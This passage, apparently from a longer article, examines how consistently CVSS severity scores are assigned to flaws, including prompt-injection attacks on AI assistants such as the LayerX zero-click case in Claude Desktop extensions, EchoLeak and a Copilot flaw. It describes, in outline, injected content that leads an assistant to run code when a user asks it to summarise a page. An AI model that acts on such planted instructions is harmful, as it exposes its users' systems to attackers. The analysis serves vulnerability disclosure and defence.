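Individual graders were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 participants regraded two of the flaws they had seen before. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity level of at least one flaw, and 51 of the 118 repeated grades (43%) differed from the first ones.

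Wunder and colleagues found that years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how closely people followed FIRST's guidance. People who consulted the documentation while grading did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it, and the median assessment took five minutes. One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector arbitrarily, to force a low score. The study used volunteers and conventional flaws, so its percentages may not carry over to prompt injection. There is little reason to expect better agreement there, though, since FIRST's examples don't cover a command such as "summarise this page".

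#### Microsoft and the national database

Official scores show similar differences. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares the values that NVD and Microsoft assigned to 40 flaws, including EchoLeak. They agreed on 263 of 320 metric values (82.2%), but only eight of the 40 vectors matched completely, and a single different value can change a score.

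| Metric | Flaws with different values | Main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 13 | Microsoft chose changed and the NVD unchanged in 12 |
| Privileges required | 10 | Mixed |
| Availability | 10 | The NVD chose the higher impact in 8 |
| User interaction | 7 | Microsoft chose required and the NVD none in 6 |
| Integrity | 7 | Microsoft chose the higher impact in 5 |
| Attack complexity | 5 | Microsoft chose high and the NVD low in all 5 |
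| Confidentiality | 5 | Mixed |
| Attack vector | 0 | |

The NVD's stated reasons suggest that missing information caused many of these differences. In the six cases where Microsoft alone required interaction, the NVD's reason was "User Interaction not identified". Where the NVD chose a higher availability impact, it explained that the source listed no limiting factors. Microsoft's engineers had presumably seen the original reports, which the NVD's analysts had not. An outside grader may well conclude that an attack requires no action from the victim if the public description doesn't mention any.

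Applying the version 3.1 formula to the listed values gives Microsoft the higher score for 17 flaws and the NVD the higher score for 15, so Microsoft didn't consistently grade flaws as less severe. The severity band differs for ten flaws, and each organisation has the higher band for five.

A similar comparison covers HiddenLayer, a company that researches the security of AI systems and issues CVE records for flaws it finds. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025), HiddenLayer's values agree with NVD's 92.6% of the time, and 21 of 32 vectors match completely. Of the 11 flaws with different vectors, eight score higher with NVD's values. If HiddenLayer inflated its scores, NVD's would usually be lower.

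These samples are small and mostly cover conventional flaws, and both organisations knew the NVD might check their work. Such checks have become rarer since the NVD cut back its own scoring in April 2026.

### What each side gains

Researchers have good reasons to want a high score, which can bring a larger bounty, more press coverage and, for a security company, more customers. LayerX sells browser security, and FireTail built a tool to detect hidden characters in AI logs. Press coverage can also make a researcher's own score look official. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reported that the LayerX flaw "was allocated a maximum-severity rating" without saying who allocated it. BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE* reported that the researchers chose the score themselves and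 that the flaw had no CVE identifier.

Researchers can defend high scores by pointing out that CVSS scores are meant to reflect the reasonable worst case. They usually can't see a vendor's logs or internal defences, so they have to grade the attack they managed to carry out. Once a vendor has declined to act, publicity may be the only way to warn users. A company that secures browsers is also likely to find browser flaws whether or not it profits from them.

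For a vendor, a low grade means a later deadline, a smaller payment and less alarm among customers. Vendors can argue that they have to compare many reports, and that an inflated score for one flaw takes engineers away from another. They also know which defences are running and how people use the product. An assistant that acts on emails and calendar events has to follow some of the instructions in them, so a vendor can't treat every instruction the assistant follows as a vulnerability.

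The evidence for bias in the scores themselves is weak. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the NVD did, and Anthropic gave Comment and Control a 9.4. But these comparisons include only flaws that a vendor accepted. A vendor that wants to avoid a high score can more easily rule a report out of scope than give it a low score. Anthropic and Google published no metric values for LayerX's and FireTail's reports, so comparisons of scores leave them out. Any vendor bias is therefore more likely to show up in what vendors refuse to grade, and nobody publishes figures on that.

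### Making a grade checkable

A reader who sees only "critical" or "7.8" has to trust whoever chose it. An outsider could test most grades if they came with the full vector, the success rate, and the exact command that triggers the attack. Each of the cases above lacks at least one of these.

| Case | Vector | Success rate | Trigger command |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerX on Claude's extensions | Not published | "Reliably", with no figure | Published in full |
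| Markopoulos on Gemini | Not published | Not given | Not given exactly |
| Microsoft's record of the Copilot flaw | Published | Not given | Not given |

Microsoft's public description of the Copilot flaw refers to "command injection" that lets an attacker run code locally. It doesn't mention prompt injection. The vector shows that a user must take part, but a customer can't learn from the record what the user has to do.

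Suppose a researcher gives the browser attack 8.6 under version 3.1 and the vendor gives it 5.3. They could argue indefinitely over the scores alone, but comparing their vectors would show that the whole gap comes from three values.

| Value in dispute | Researcher | Vendor | Score after each change | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | None | Required | 8.6 to 7.4 | The trigger command |
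| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | 7.4 to 6.5 | An account of which access controls the attack crosses |
| Attack complexity | Low | High | 6.5 to 5.3 | The success rate, and how easily the attacker can retry |

Naming the command largely settles the first value. A researcher who reports that the victim must type "summarise this page" can't easily maintain that nobody but the attacker takes part. Naming the command also lets the vendor try similar requests. In LayerX's case, anyone with the same extensions could test whether Claude runs the code when the user merely asks what is on her calendar. If it does, the attack is considerably more dangerous than LayerX's demonstration suggests, but fewer users will trigger it if the request must include the words "take care of it".

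A vendor can use the researcher's reported success rate to work out how many attempts a fair test needs. If the researcher reports 18 successes in 20 attempts and the vendor gets two in 20, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the two should compare model versions, settings and defences. If the researcher reports three in 20 and the vendor gets none in ten, the results may not conflict, since an attack with a true success rate of 15% has about a 20% chance of failing all ten times.

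Scope is harder to settle by experiment because it depends on where one security authority ends and another begins. The dispute between LayerX and Anthropic is also hard to settle by experiment. A published vector would have shown how LayerX reached 10, but Anthropic could have accepted every value in it and still maintained that users are responsible for the extensions they install. Others can check that position only if the vendor publishes its threat model before it receives the report, with examples of the tool combinations it will and won't defend.
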